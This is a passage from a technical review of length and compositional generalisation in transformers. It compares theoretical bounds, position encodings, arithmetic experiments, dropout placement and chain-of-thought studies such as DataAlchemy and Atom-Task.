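For transformers that round every number to a fixed number of bits, including inside attention, Yang and colleagues do give a limit on the string length needed. It is exponential in the size of the model, and they show that some tasks need strings that long. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2^p copies of the letter *a*. With p = 20, it rejects every string of up to a million letters, so strings of that length can't distinguish it from a model that rejects everything.

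Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also account for the number of training strings. They study fixed-precision transformers without position encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is. This class is weaker than C-RASP and can't compute majority at every length. In their setup, one transformer defines the correct answers, and the learner picks another that fits the training strings.

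The proof uses a machine that reads a string and tracks whether the two transformers have disagreed. The machine has a finite number of states and never returns to one it has left. If it can change state at most C times, then two transformers that agree on all strings of up to C letters agree on every string.

Random training strings have to be longer than this because most letters don't trigger a move. With an alphabet of s letters, each letter triggers the next move with probability at least 1/s. The guaranteed error is proportional to 1/(N × a), where N is the number of strings and a is the probability that K letters trigger at least C moves. The table applies this formula to a two-letter alphabet with C = 10. The last two columns give the data needed for the same guarantee, relative to the lowest amount in that column.

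| Maximum string length K | Probability a | Strings needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 363 |
| 15 | 15% | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 59% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 89% | 1.1 | 1 |
| 40 | 99.97% | 1 | 1.4 |

Below length 10, no number of strings gives a guarantee. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Increasing it from 25 to 40 saves few strings and uses more tokens overall. Henry and colleagues construct targets for which the error is of this order, so a tighter proof could not remove the trade-off.

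They tested the prediction by training transformers in the ordinary way on three kinds of task, such as deciding whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared. For the same number of training tokens, models trained on fewer but longer strings often did better on strings five times the training length. More complex targets needed both longer training strings and more of them. These results fit the theory, but developers can't use it to choose a training length, because its constants depend on how many different values the computer's arithmetic can represent and are enormous at ordinary precision.

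### How well theories predict small trained models

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories on 19 tasks that a transformer must solve in one pass. The tasks include questions about bit strings, looking up items in a list, binary addition, matching brackets and finding paths through graphs. Under each theory, a task is either easy or hard, and the researchers proved many of the missing labels.

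In their first experiment, they trained a four-layer transformer separately on each input size from 8 to 256, with up to 65,536 examples, and tested it on new examples of the same size. In the second, the length test described earlier, they tried 27 designs for each task, combining three model sizes with nine position encodings. A model had to score at least 90% after the correction for guessing. The table gives the number of correct predictions, and its last row gives the number that a rule calling every task hard would have got right.

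| Theory | What it uses to represent a transformer | Same size (of 19) | Larger sizes (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention that reads one earlier position at a time | 15 | 10 |
| AC⁰ | Shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits, with gates that can also count | 10 | 8 |
| C-RASP | Programs that count over earlier positions | 16 | 13 |
| MPC | Machines that exchange messages in a few rounds | 10 | 8 |
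| BAPO | A limit on information passed from earlier to later text | 12 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | How often changing one input bit changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Always "hard" | | 11 | 10 |

C-RASP is the only theory covering all the tasks that beats the "always hard" rule on larger sizes. It was right on eight of the nine tasks it labelled hard and five of the seven it labelled easy. This is decent support for the RASP-L idea, although 16 related tasks are a small sample. One of the 13 correct predictions depends on a single training run, because only one of 135 runs on matching one kind of bracket nested to any depth extended to size 256.

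C-RASP wrongly labelled one task hard because it omits attention's ability to select a position by its content. In this task, the model has to find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. Five of the 27 designs learned this and extended it to size 256. A C-RASP program can't select a position in the same way because it gives equal weight to every position it counts. Altabaa and colleagues proved that on a related lookup task, a C-RASP program has to grow exponentially with the length of the keys, while a single attention head only has to grow linearly. C-RASP made two other errors, both on tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth, which it labelled easy. Small transformers learned both tasks at the training sizes but failed to extend them to larger ones.

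### What worst cases and ideal learners leave out

Yang and colleagues study a learner that sees every string up to a given length and fits them all perfectly. They argue that whatever is difficult for this learner must be at least as difficult for ordinary training. This is true of guarantees that cover every possible target, but not necessarily of a particular task, because training may favour the general rule long before the data have ruled out every alternative. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, generalisation on the majority task extended from size 32 to 256 without any such guarantee.

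Ordinary training can also fail where an ideal learner would succeed. For example, even on eight-bit strings, of which only 256 exist, the small transformers trained on parity got no more than 59% of their training examples right. One explanation comes from the sensitivity theory. Changing any one bit of a string changes its parity, and Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that for such functions, small changes to a good set of weights ruin it, which makes good weights hard to find by training.

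The form of the training examples matters too. The small transformers failed to learn to tell whether a graph contains a given connection when each example gave only the final answer, but succeeded when the examples gave an answer for every connection. The task is the same in both cases, so a theory of what transformers can express can't explain the difference.

Henry and colleagues study a learner that is closer to real training. It draws weights at random until they fit the data, so it favours functions that many settings of the weights produce, as ordinary training may also do. Their theory correctly predicts that the complexity of the target strongly affects how much data the model needs. But in the experiments, the size of the trained model mattered even less than the theory suggests.

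Most of these theories also don't explain how position encodings affect training. In Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, the encoding that let a model extend to larger sizes differed from task to task. Encodings based on relative distance worked for finding what followed the previous occurrence of a token, while the only model that succeeded on brackets nested to any depth had no position encoding.

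## Controlled experiments on input length

A transformer uses the same parameters for long and short inputs, but the computation inside each layer changes with length. Attention brings information to a position by scoring each available token, turning the scores into weights that add up to one, and using them to take a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. A longer input adds tokens to this average and puts some of them at positions and distances from one another that never occurred in training.

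### Why longer inputs cause errors

Untrained positions are the most direct cause of failure on longer inputs. Basic attention ignores word order, so most transformers add a position encoding. If the model learns a separate vector for each position, and no training input went past position 40, the vector for position 41 still has its random starting values. Henry and colleagues describe such encodings as "inherently undefined" beyond the training length.

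Attention can also spread over too many tokens. The usual formula, softmax, gives a token with score s a weight proportional to e^(s/T), where the temperature T controls how sharply the weights favour the highest score. Suppose T is 1 and the token the model needs scores exactly 5 points more than each of the others. That token gets 88% of the weight among 20 others, 43% among 200 and 7% among 2,000. To keep 88% among 2,000, its lead would have to grow from 5 to about 9.6. Lowering T as the input grows has the same effect as widening the lead. Changing the attention formula can also help. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a redesigned attention layer still gave correct answers at a thousand times its training size, on a task where softmax attention fails.

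Finally, the model may have learned a rule that works only at the training length, like the shortcut for four-letter strings that fails on NOTEBOOK. Such a rule would fail at other lengths even with well-trained position vectors and perfectly sharp attention.

### Position encodings

The main encodings differ in what a longer input leaves untrained.

| Encoding | How it marks position | What happens on longer inputs |
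|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Adds a learned vector for each position | New positions have untrained vectors |
| Relative | Adjusts each score by the distance between two tokens | New positions cause no problem, but new distances can |
| ALiBi, a simple relative encoding | Subtracts a penalty that grows with distance | The penalty works at any distance but favours nearby tokens |
| Rotary (RoPE) | Rotates the vectors behind each score by an angle that depends on position | Longer distances produce rotations that never occurred in training |
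| None (NoPE) | Nothing explicit, but each token can use only earlier ones, which reveals some order | No vector is missing, but attention still spreads |
| Randomised | Assigns increasing position numbers at random from a large range during training | Later positions are already trained |
| Place within a number | Counts digits from the start of each number | Digits in the same column share an encoding |

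*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tests whether new positions or new distances cause errors on longer inputs. Every input was 256 tokens long, and only the delay before copying varied. The models were trained to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, and accuracy within that range was high with RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding. On shorter and longer delays, RoPE, the usual choice in large language models, did worst and no encoding did best. Every position in the 256-token window had occurred in training, so unfamiliar distances are enough to cause errors. Training on a wider range of delays raised accuracy beyond the range, but less than proportionally.

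NoPE is not always the best choice. In length tests by Altabaa and colleagues, sinusoidal encodings, which mark absolute positions with fixed waves, generalised to longer lists when the model had to look up an item by its index.

### Adding longer numbers

Addition is the standard test because the procedure is short and the answers are easy to check. In ordinary notation, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from all the later columns, so most experimenters write numbers backwards, with the units first. Each answer digit then depends on two input digits and one carry.

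The other difficulty is finding those two digits, because they are farther apart in longer numbers. A model trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has to match digits at most 21 positions apart, but in 100-digit numbers they are 101 positions apart.

One remedy is to label the columns in the text. With these "index hints", 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. In 2024 Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with randomised positions and FIRE, a relative encoding that learns a function of distance. Their best model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits and scored about 99% on 100-digit sums. *Position as Probability* (2025), which compares earlier results, reports 0% for the same hints with RoPE. Even with FIRE, one random seed could give near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits and another 0% at 90 digits.

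*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) instead puts each digit's column in the position encoding. Its Abacus embeddings give all digits in the same column the same vector. During training, the column count starts at a random number from 1 to 100, so 20-digit numbers train the vectors up to about position 120. At test time the count starts at 1, so a 100-digit number uses only trained vectors. *Position Coupling* (2024) similarly gives related digits the same position.

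| Experiment | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yongchao Zhou and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 digits | About 99% at best |
| McLeish and colleagues, standard layers | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 92.9% |
| McLeish and colleagues, repeated layers | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 99.1% |
| *Position Coupling* | 160 digits | Up to 500 digits | High |

McLeish and colleagues report an average of three runs, which is stronger evidence of reliability than a best run. The improvement to 99.1% came from feeding the input back into every layer and reusing the same layer. Their models also handled 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, but the researchers acknowledge that the method can't go past the trained positions. Training length still matters even with a good encoding. In *Position Coupling*, a one-layer model did well on 500-digit sums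 after training on up to 160 digits, but not after training on up to 40 or 80. The figure of 160 could not have been calculated from any of the bounds in the previous section.

These experiments show that a small transformer can learn the carrying procedure and apply it to much longer numbers when the encoding lines up the columns, but not that it can learn which digits belong in the same column without that help. More recent results suggest this is still hard, since none of the 27 designs that Altabaa and colleagues tried extended binary addition to size 256. Accuracy at the training sizes also varied widely between seeds and improved with more data, so alignment was probably not the only problem.

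### Whether attention still finds the right tokens

Pretraining doesn't remove the length problem, as Anil and colleagues found in 2022. In *Attend or Perish* (2025), Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and checked which tokens they attended to. A program solved each problem step by step and recorded which earlier tokens each output token depended on. Every character was a separate token, which ruled out differences in how tokenisers group digits.

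| Task | Training length | Test length | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1–4 digits | 5–10 digits | 97% → 2% | 100% → 45% | 100% → 3% |
| Multiplication | 1–3 digits | 4–6 digits | 86% → 0% | 56% → 0% | 90% → 0% |
| Reversing a string | 1–10 characters | 11–50 characters | 96% → 54% | 99% → 22% | 97% → 6% |
| Tracking two on-off switches | 10 commands | 11–100 commands | 100% → 99% | 100% → 89% | 100% → 90% |

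The scores before the arrows are for training lengths and those after are for longer inputs. Exact match makes the drop in addition look more complete than it was. Llama still got 65% of individual output tokens right on longer sums, far more than guessing would give. But at 65% per digit, it would get all eight digits of an answer right only about 3% of the time. In the switch task, the answer is either on or off, so guessing would score about 50%.

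The first version of *Attend or Perish* (2025) measured what share of Llama's attention went to the necessary tokens. On longer inputs, the share fell from 13.8% to 7.8% in addition and from 8.4% to 4.5% in string reversal. Spiegel and colleagues also examined a single attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer) during string reversal. Its attention stayed concentrated but moved to a distant, irrelevant token, so in that head attention had not simply spread over more tokens. They suspect that RoPE produces unreliable scores at distances absent from training, which fits Nevermann and Gros's results.

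To test whether misplaced attention caused the errors, the experimenters selected the attention heads that had followed the correct pattern on short inputs and added weight to the necessary tokens on long inputs. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the models could still use the right tokens when they attended to them, but weaker evidence that they had kept the whole procedure, because the experimenters' program chose the tokens, which is nearly the whole task in string reversal.

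Poor attention doesn't explain every error. In the switch task, Llama put 38% of its attention on the necessary tokens when it was wrong and 19% when it was right. Results for models trained from scratch are mostly uninformative, since those models scored only 9% on addition and 5% on string reversal even at the training lengths.

### Separate rules for separate lengths

Attending to the right tokens would not help a model whose rule works only at certain lengths. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, looked for such rules using sums of a list of numbers modulo m, that is, the remainder after dividing the sum by m. They compared transformers with recurrent networks, which carry information forward in a fixed-size memory, using both the older LSTM and the newer dense state-space model.

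Each model learned from one of three types of supervision: the final answer alone, a chain of thought listing all the running totals after the input, or an aligned chain that gives each running total as its number arrives. The table shows scores for sums modulo 3 on lists of 40 numbers, after training on lists of 2 to 20. A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
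|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned chain of thought | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Transformers scored between 0.00 and 0.04 at twice the training length across all moduli, training lengths and types of supervision. The recurrent networks scored near 1.00 in most settings with aligned chains, although the LSTM failed in some settings where the modulus was large and training was weighted towards short lists. The recurrent networks scored near zero with ordinary chains, probably because they had to remember the whole list before writing the first total.

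With only final answers, the transformer never learned the modulo-3 task even for lists of up to 20, so its score at 40 doesn't show whether it can generalise to longer lists. With ordinary chains, it learned those shorter lists from about 1,200 examples but still scored at chance on longer ones. The transformer follows the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each absolute position, so the vectors for about half the positions in each test sequence were untrained. This alone could produce a score near zero.

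A second measurement avoids the problem by staying within the training lengths. Ebrahimi and colleagues found the smallest dataset from which a model could learn each length separately, added up the sizes, and divided the total by the number of examples one model needed to learn all the lengths together. A result well above 1 means learning one length helps with others. For sums modulo 5 with ordinary chains of thought, the transformer's result was 0.28, so a single model needed about 3.6 times as much data as all the separate models combined. Recurrent networks scored well above 1 with final answers or aligned chains. The transformer's result is better evidence for length-specific rules than the near-zero scores on longer lists, although separate position vectors may make it harder to share learning across lengths.

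### Training duration and regularisation

Training a model for longer can worsen its performance on inputs longer than those it was trained on, even while its performance at the training length holds up. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 2,000-token windows of text and tested them at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-text tasks.

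Weight decay is a standard method that pulls the weights towards zero throughout training. With weight decay, performance on longer text peaked at around 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps with a RULER score 55% higher, but fell to almost half that peak by the end of training, at about 80,000 steps. Vasylenko and colleagues call this overfitting to length.

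Dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training, reduced the decline. By step 12,000, a version of it had beaten the best score of either other model, and at step 44,000 it was 60% ahead of the model without weight decay. The placement of dropout matters because transformers normalise the values entering each part of a layer, rescaling them to a standard size. Dropout enlarges the remaining values to compensate for the missing ones, which raises the average squared size. If normalisation comes afterwards, it shrinks the values more in training than in use, when dropout is off. Applying dropout after normalisation keeps the average values equal between training and use, and a variance-preserving version also comes closer to matching how much the values vary.

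The researchers then continued training SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on windows of 4,000 tokens. In the needle test, a model must find one fact planted in a long text.

| Continued training | Needle, 8,000 tokens | Needle, 256,000 | RULER, 4,000 | RULER, 8,000 | RULER, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Without weight decay | 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 1.1 | 0 |
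| Dropout before normalisation | 82.2 | 0 | 76.1 | 22.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 100 | 74.1 | 50.6 | 25.5 |
| Variance-preserving dropout | 100 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 | 27.4 |

All five models shared a design in which some layers could use only the most recent 4,000 tokens and the others had no position encoding, so untrained position vectors can't explain the failures in the first two rows. However, dropout lowered RULER scores at the training length by 6 to 9 points, and it didn't solve the problem of spreading attention. In a related experiment with 8,000-token windows, sharpening attention on longer inputs raised scores on a test of learning from examples by about 4 points at the training length and 8 points at 256,000 tokens.

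Most of these tasks involve finding and using information in text, so they don't show that dropout helps with longer calculations. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues found that dropout severely harmed extrapolation in addition. Vasylenko and colleagues attribute this to the usual placement of dropout before normalisation. That is plausible, but testing addition with the corrected placement would be more direct. The effect of training duration may not be universal either. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), which studies a different kind of model, longer training was associated with better length generalisation in both addition and multiplication.

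### Summarised chains of thought

Another approach avoids giving the model long inputs. In a summarised chain of thought, the model writes a segment of reasoning, ends it with a summary, and starts the next segment with only that summary as input. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) used this method, which others had proposed, to train small transformers on Sudoku. The training examples came from a program that fills in cells, guesses when it has to, and backtracks when a guess fails. Each segment had 512 tokens of reasoning, and the summary recorded the state of the search.

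A 12-layer model trained on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning solved 99.96% of a random sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which needs between 1 and 9 million tokens. The longest of these solutions is about 2,200 times the training limit. Six-layer models trained with ordinary chains of thought failed on puzzles that needed many more tokens than the training puzzles, whether the training limit was 1,024 tokens or 16,384.

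The summarised version is an easier test of length because only the number of segments grows. Within each segment, the model sees only positions and distances it saw in training, and it attends to no more tokens than it did then. A rule that works only for segments of this size would be enough. The model must still apply the same procedure thousands of times with very few errors. A solution of a million tokens has about 2,000 segments. If errors are independent and any error ruins the solution, a 92% success rate means at most about one error in 23,000 segments.

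The method also depends on the summary staying short. A Sudoku grid always has 81 cells, so a summary of the search is about as long for a hard puzzle as for an easy one. If the task is to add two numbers, however, the summary would have to include all the digits still to be added. For a model trained on 20-digit numbers, the first summary for a 100-digit sum would be longer than any in training, and the model would again face unfamiliar positions and distances.

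## Controlled experiments on reasoning with written steps

The Sudoku models wrote millions of tokens correctly because every segment resembled the ones they had trained on. Two studies of string puzzles got different results when the sequence of steps was new. Zhao and colleagues trained models on two-step problems and found that they almost never solved a new combination of the same two operations. Liang and colleagues trained a model on three-step problems, and it solved 79% of nine-step problems. The models in both studies wrote out the string after each operation, so written steps alone can't explain the difference.

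### Two operations, learned from scratch

Zhao and colleagues call their problem generator DataAlchemy. It works like the toy task, except that *shift* moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. Given APPL and the instruction "shift, rotate", a correct response contains NCCY, then the remaining instruction (rotate), then the answer CCYN. The researchers trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and most experiments used four-letter strings.

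Exact match was 100% when the test used the same instructions as training. The table shows what happened with new ones.

| Instructions in training | Instruction in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs except rotate, rotate | rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| All pairs except shift, shift | shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Only shift, rotate | rotate, shift | 0% | 100% |
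| Only rotate, shift | shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |

A two-operation problem has only one intermediate string, so in the top two rows the models carried out the first operation correctly and the second one wrongly. Even the 0.01% score is a coincidence. Shifting and rotating give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, such as ANAN, so a model that always used the wrong second operation would score about 0.006%.

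Zhao and colleagues take the bottom two rows as evidence that the written steps are unfaithful, since wrong steps led to right answers. But these models had trained on only one instruction, so nothing in the data taught them to follow it. They used the sequence from training, which gives the same answer as the reverse order.

Order matters when rotating and reversing a string. After training only on "rotate, reverse", models scored 0% on both the steps and the answers for "reverse, rotate". When the training set contained every pair except "reverse, reverse", they answered 9% of those problems correctly. Rotating the string instead of reversing it the second time would give the right answer for only 1 string in 26, or about 4%, so that mistake doesn't account for all of the successes.

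The missing combinations were easy to add, since fine-tuning with a share of new examples as small as 0.015% was enough for models to learn an unseen instruction quickly. If that share refers to all four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples. Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. However, they found that instructions closer to the trained ones were easier to learn, which suggests that the models reused some of what they had already learned. New strings were harder to learn. Models scored zero on unfamiliar arrangements of letters, and fine-tuning helped only when the added strings closely resembled the test strings.

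### Longer strings, fewer steps and damaged prompts

In the length test, models trained on four-letter strings were tested on strings of two to six letters. Exact match was zero at every new length, but the edit distances suggest a different conclusion. The last column shows the smallest edit distance possible for a four-letter answer, assuming the researchers divided the number of edits by the length of the longer string.

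| String length | Exact match | Edit distance of answers | Minimum for a four-letter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0% | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0% | 0.334 | 0.333 |

The match is nearly perfect. The models apparently gave the correct answer with letters added or dropped to make four. For IGLLQ with "shift, rotate", for example, the correct answer is TYYDV, and the model answered TYYV. Its intermediate string was worse, TYY instead of VTYYD. At most of the new lengths, the written steps were further from correct than the answers. As with Lake and Baroni's long commands, much of the failure came from producing the wrong number of symbols. Every answer in the training data had four letters. Packing training texts together exposed the models to a range of effective lengths and improved the results.

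The step-count test varied the mix of one-, two- and three-step problems in training. Models did well on step counts included in the mix and failed on the others. In one printed example of failure, a model trained only on "shift, shift" was tested on a single shift of the string AABD. Each shift moves every letter 13 places, so the correct response was NNOQ, and a second shift would restore AABD. The model wrote NOAZNNOQ, repeated the shift instruction, and answered AABD.

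The last four letters before the repeated instruction are the correct answer. The model then shifted them again, as in every training chain. Zhao and colleagues think the model used the eight letters as padding to stretch a one-step problem to the length of a two-step one. NOAZ does not correspond to any step.

A simpler possible explanation for the same wrong answer is that the model learned to copy the question. Every answer in this training set was identical to the question, so copying would also have scored 100% in training and produced AABD here. The failure is more surprising because the one-step prompt looks exactly like the end of a two-step chain: a string, one remaining shift and the marker that opens the answer. The model had been trained on this step thousands of times as the second half of a chain but could not use it at the start of one.

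Zhao and colleagues also altered prompts by inserting a noise token, deleting a token or replacing one with noise. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise level rose from 5% to 30%. Insertions lowered accuracy the most, and changes to the letters or operations lowered it more than changes elsewhere. These results are hard to interpret because the noise token was absent from training. Also, deleting an operation turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, which the models already could not solve.

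Finally, the researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models on DataAlchemy problems.

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar instructions, two steps | 100% | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One step | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the prompt | 32.3% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the prompt | 1.09% | 0.22% |

### Five operations and a pretrained model

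In Atom-Task, Liang and colleagues use strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reverse the string, swap each letter for its partner, duplicate every letter, remove consecutive duplicates, and rotate. They fine-tuned the pretrained 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The three main training sets each had about 5,000 steps in total. One contained 5,000 one-step problems, another 1,666 three-step problems, and the third a mixture of three- and five-step problems. Each five-step problem used at most two different operations.

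| Training problems | Written steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| One step | No | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

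Each score is an average over three runs with one worked example in the prompt. Without the example, the model trained on three steps still solved 82.5% of seven-step problems, so the example helped but was not essential.

Accuracy drops more at nine steps than a constant error rate per step would explain. At a constant rate, a model that solves 99.3% of three-step problems should solve about 98% of nine-step ones, but it solves 79%. One likely reason is that deeper problems start with a longer list of operations than any in training. Another is that deeper problems tend to have longer strings, because each duplication doubles the string.

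To test new combinations, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all multi-step training problems but kept it in the one-step problems. Accuracy on nine-step problems then ranged from 67%, when the removed operation was duplication, to 87%, when it was reversal. If the test draws the five operations equally often, about 87% of nine-step problems contain the removed one, so a model that could not combine it with others would score at most about 13%. Without written steps, accuracy on these problems was 6% when reversal was removed.

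The usual Atom-Task format restates the current string and the remaining operations at each step. Removing both reminders, so that each step contained only the operation and its output, lowered average accuracy from 97% to 96% at three steps and from 85% to 68% at seven. The current string was still available as the output of the previous step, but the model had to work out which operation came next. Because both reminders were removed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Results also varied widely between runs.

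They then fine-tuned two models on 30,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a related set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained with steps | Trained without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.4% | 79.2% | 19.4% |

The scores of the models trained with steps stayed within about three points even when the training examples were chosen to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than the Atom-Task results because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the two datasets belong to the same family and Qwen could already solve most of the problems. Qwen's score probably fell to 19% because training on bare answers taught it to skip steps it would otherwise have written.

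### Why the results differ

Small model size alone does not seem to explain these failures. Goedecke, in a blog post critical of the DataAlchemy paper, describes its model as a small transformer with about 600,000 parameters. But Zhao and colleagues found the same failures in models with up to 3 billion parameters, and their fine-tuned models were larger than Qwen3-4B.

The studies' scoring methods explain little of the gap on new combinations, because DataAlchemy models failed on these even when only the final answer counted. Scoring matters more for string length, where exact match gave no credit to answers one letter short.

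Explicit state does not explain the difference between the studies' results either, because a DataAlchemy chain also states the current string and the operation still to be applied. In Atom-Task, removing the reminders lowered the score by 18 points at seven steps, a large drop that still left it well above zero.

Training on problems of several depths helps, but it isn't necessary for generalising to deeper problems. In Atom-Task, a model trained only on three-step problems reached 79% accuracy at nine steps, and adding five-step problems to the training data raised this to 90%. Some DataAlchemy models were also trained at a single depth, two steps. However, the AABD failure occurred on a one-step problem, and Liang and colleagues never tested their three-step model on problems that short.

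The number of operations and instructions is a stronger candidate. DataAlchemy's main experiments have two operations and therefore four possible pairs, and models trained on at most three of them. The rule "after a rotation, shift" fits that training set perfectly. Five operations allow 125 three-step instructions, and a model that treated each one as a separate case would have few examples of each. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), a transformer trained from scratch on 100 combinations of functions with written steps could solve all other combinations that kept the functions in their usual order. Pretraining is therefore not always necessary. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) attributes much of the variation between earlier results to composition equivalence and module coverage, for models trained with or without intermediate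 outputs.

The starting model probably also matters. After training only on single steps, Qwen3-4B solved 92% of three-step problems, so it must have learned to chain steps during pretraining or from the worked example in the prompt. Training on a tenth of the three-step set, about 167 problems, was enough for it to solve 92% of three-step problems and 59% of seven-step problems. Corrupting a fifth of the training steps did not clearly reduce accuracy. These results fit a model that already had most of the skill and needed to learn the format. Liang and colleagues' Atom-Task results don't include a score from before fine-tuning, which would have shown how much of the skill the model already had.

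Despite their pretraining, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B still failed to generalise in DataAlchemy, but they were fine-tuned for much longer than Liang and colleagues' three-step model. Their fine-tuning ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples counting repeats, compared with about 5,000 for the three-step model. Long training on a few instructions may have replaced a general skill with a narrow one, although neither study tested this.

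Zhao and colleagues show that training on written steps does not guarantee that a model learns a step it can reuse, even at 3 billion parameters. Their description of chain-of-thought reasoning as a "brittle mirage" claims more than this result supports. They also did not train models to answer directly, so they cannot tell whether written steps helped or hurt. Liang and colleagues show that a lightly fine-tuned model can extend written steps to three times the training depth, but they do not show where that ability came from.

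A joint experiment would have to swap the models and amounts of training between the two tasks. One run could train a small transformer from scratch on Atom-Task, with as many examples as it needs to master three steps. Another could fine-tune Qwen3-4B on DataAlchemy with 1,666 problems instead of millions. Only the first model should generalise if the variety of instructions is decisive, and only the second if the starting model and light training are. Both runs would need tests on shorter as well as longer problems, and separate scores for steps and answers.

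### When written proofs help and when they hurt

Both string tasks have short chains. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied much longer ones with PITA, a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic. A statement counts as true if it holds for all truth values of its variables, as "p implies (p or q)" does. Each statement comes with a proof written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. For false statements, the "proof" is a record of a search that tries every option and fails.

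Tong and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to answer true or false, either after writing out the proof or immediately. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. They distinguish a task's depth, the number of distinct proof states in the written search, from its breadth, the number of different statements of a given size.

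This depth includes dead ends that later steps don't depend on, so it is not the same as reasoning depth. For instance, a proof in the "or" tasks below may have many states, but the model only has to check whether one name appears in a list.

| Task | Shape | Direct answer | With proof | Direct, balanced | With proof, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | Broad | 78.6% | 88.3% | 79.7% | 88–89% |
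| Only "implies" | Broad | 34.8% | 76.4% | 59.1% | 67–70% |
| Only "or" after "implies" | Narrow | 100% | 96.6% | 100% | 96–97% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow and deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 34–59% |

The scores are for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, except on the pigeonhole problems, where they are for the 7-billion-parameter version. These problems ask whether a given set of pigeons must share a hole. Balanced accuracy gives true and false statements equal weight. It is a range where some outputs had no answer, because the records don't show whether the statements in those problems were true or false.

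Balancing matters most for the "implies" task, where it shrinks the advantage of writing proofs from 42 points to about 10. In that task, 99% of training statements were true but only 14% of test statements were, so a tendency to answer "true" lowered test accuracy. Extra training text doesn't explain the advantage either. When Tong and colleagues continued training models that had already learned from proofs, using a similar number of target tokens, those that kept writing proofs still did better on both broad tasks.

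On the pigeonhole problems, the models that wrote proofs failed to reach an answer 49% of the time within a limit of about 32,000 tokens. When they did answer, they were less accurate than the direct models on both true and false statements. Depth may not be the only cause of these results. Tong and colleagues built all 51,000 pigeonhole statements from 36 sets of conditions by moving the brackets. If versions of the same conditions fell on both sides of the length cut-off, a direct model could have memorised the answer instead of working it out. They also note that their comparison doesn't isolate depth and breadth from other differences between the tasks, such as vocabulary and token length.

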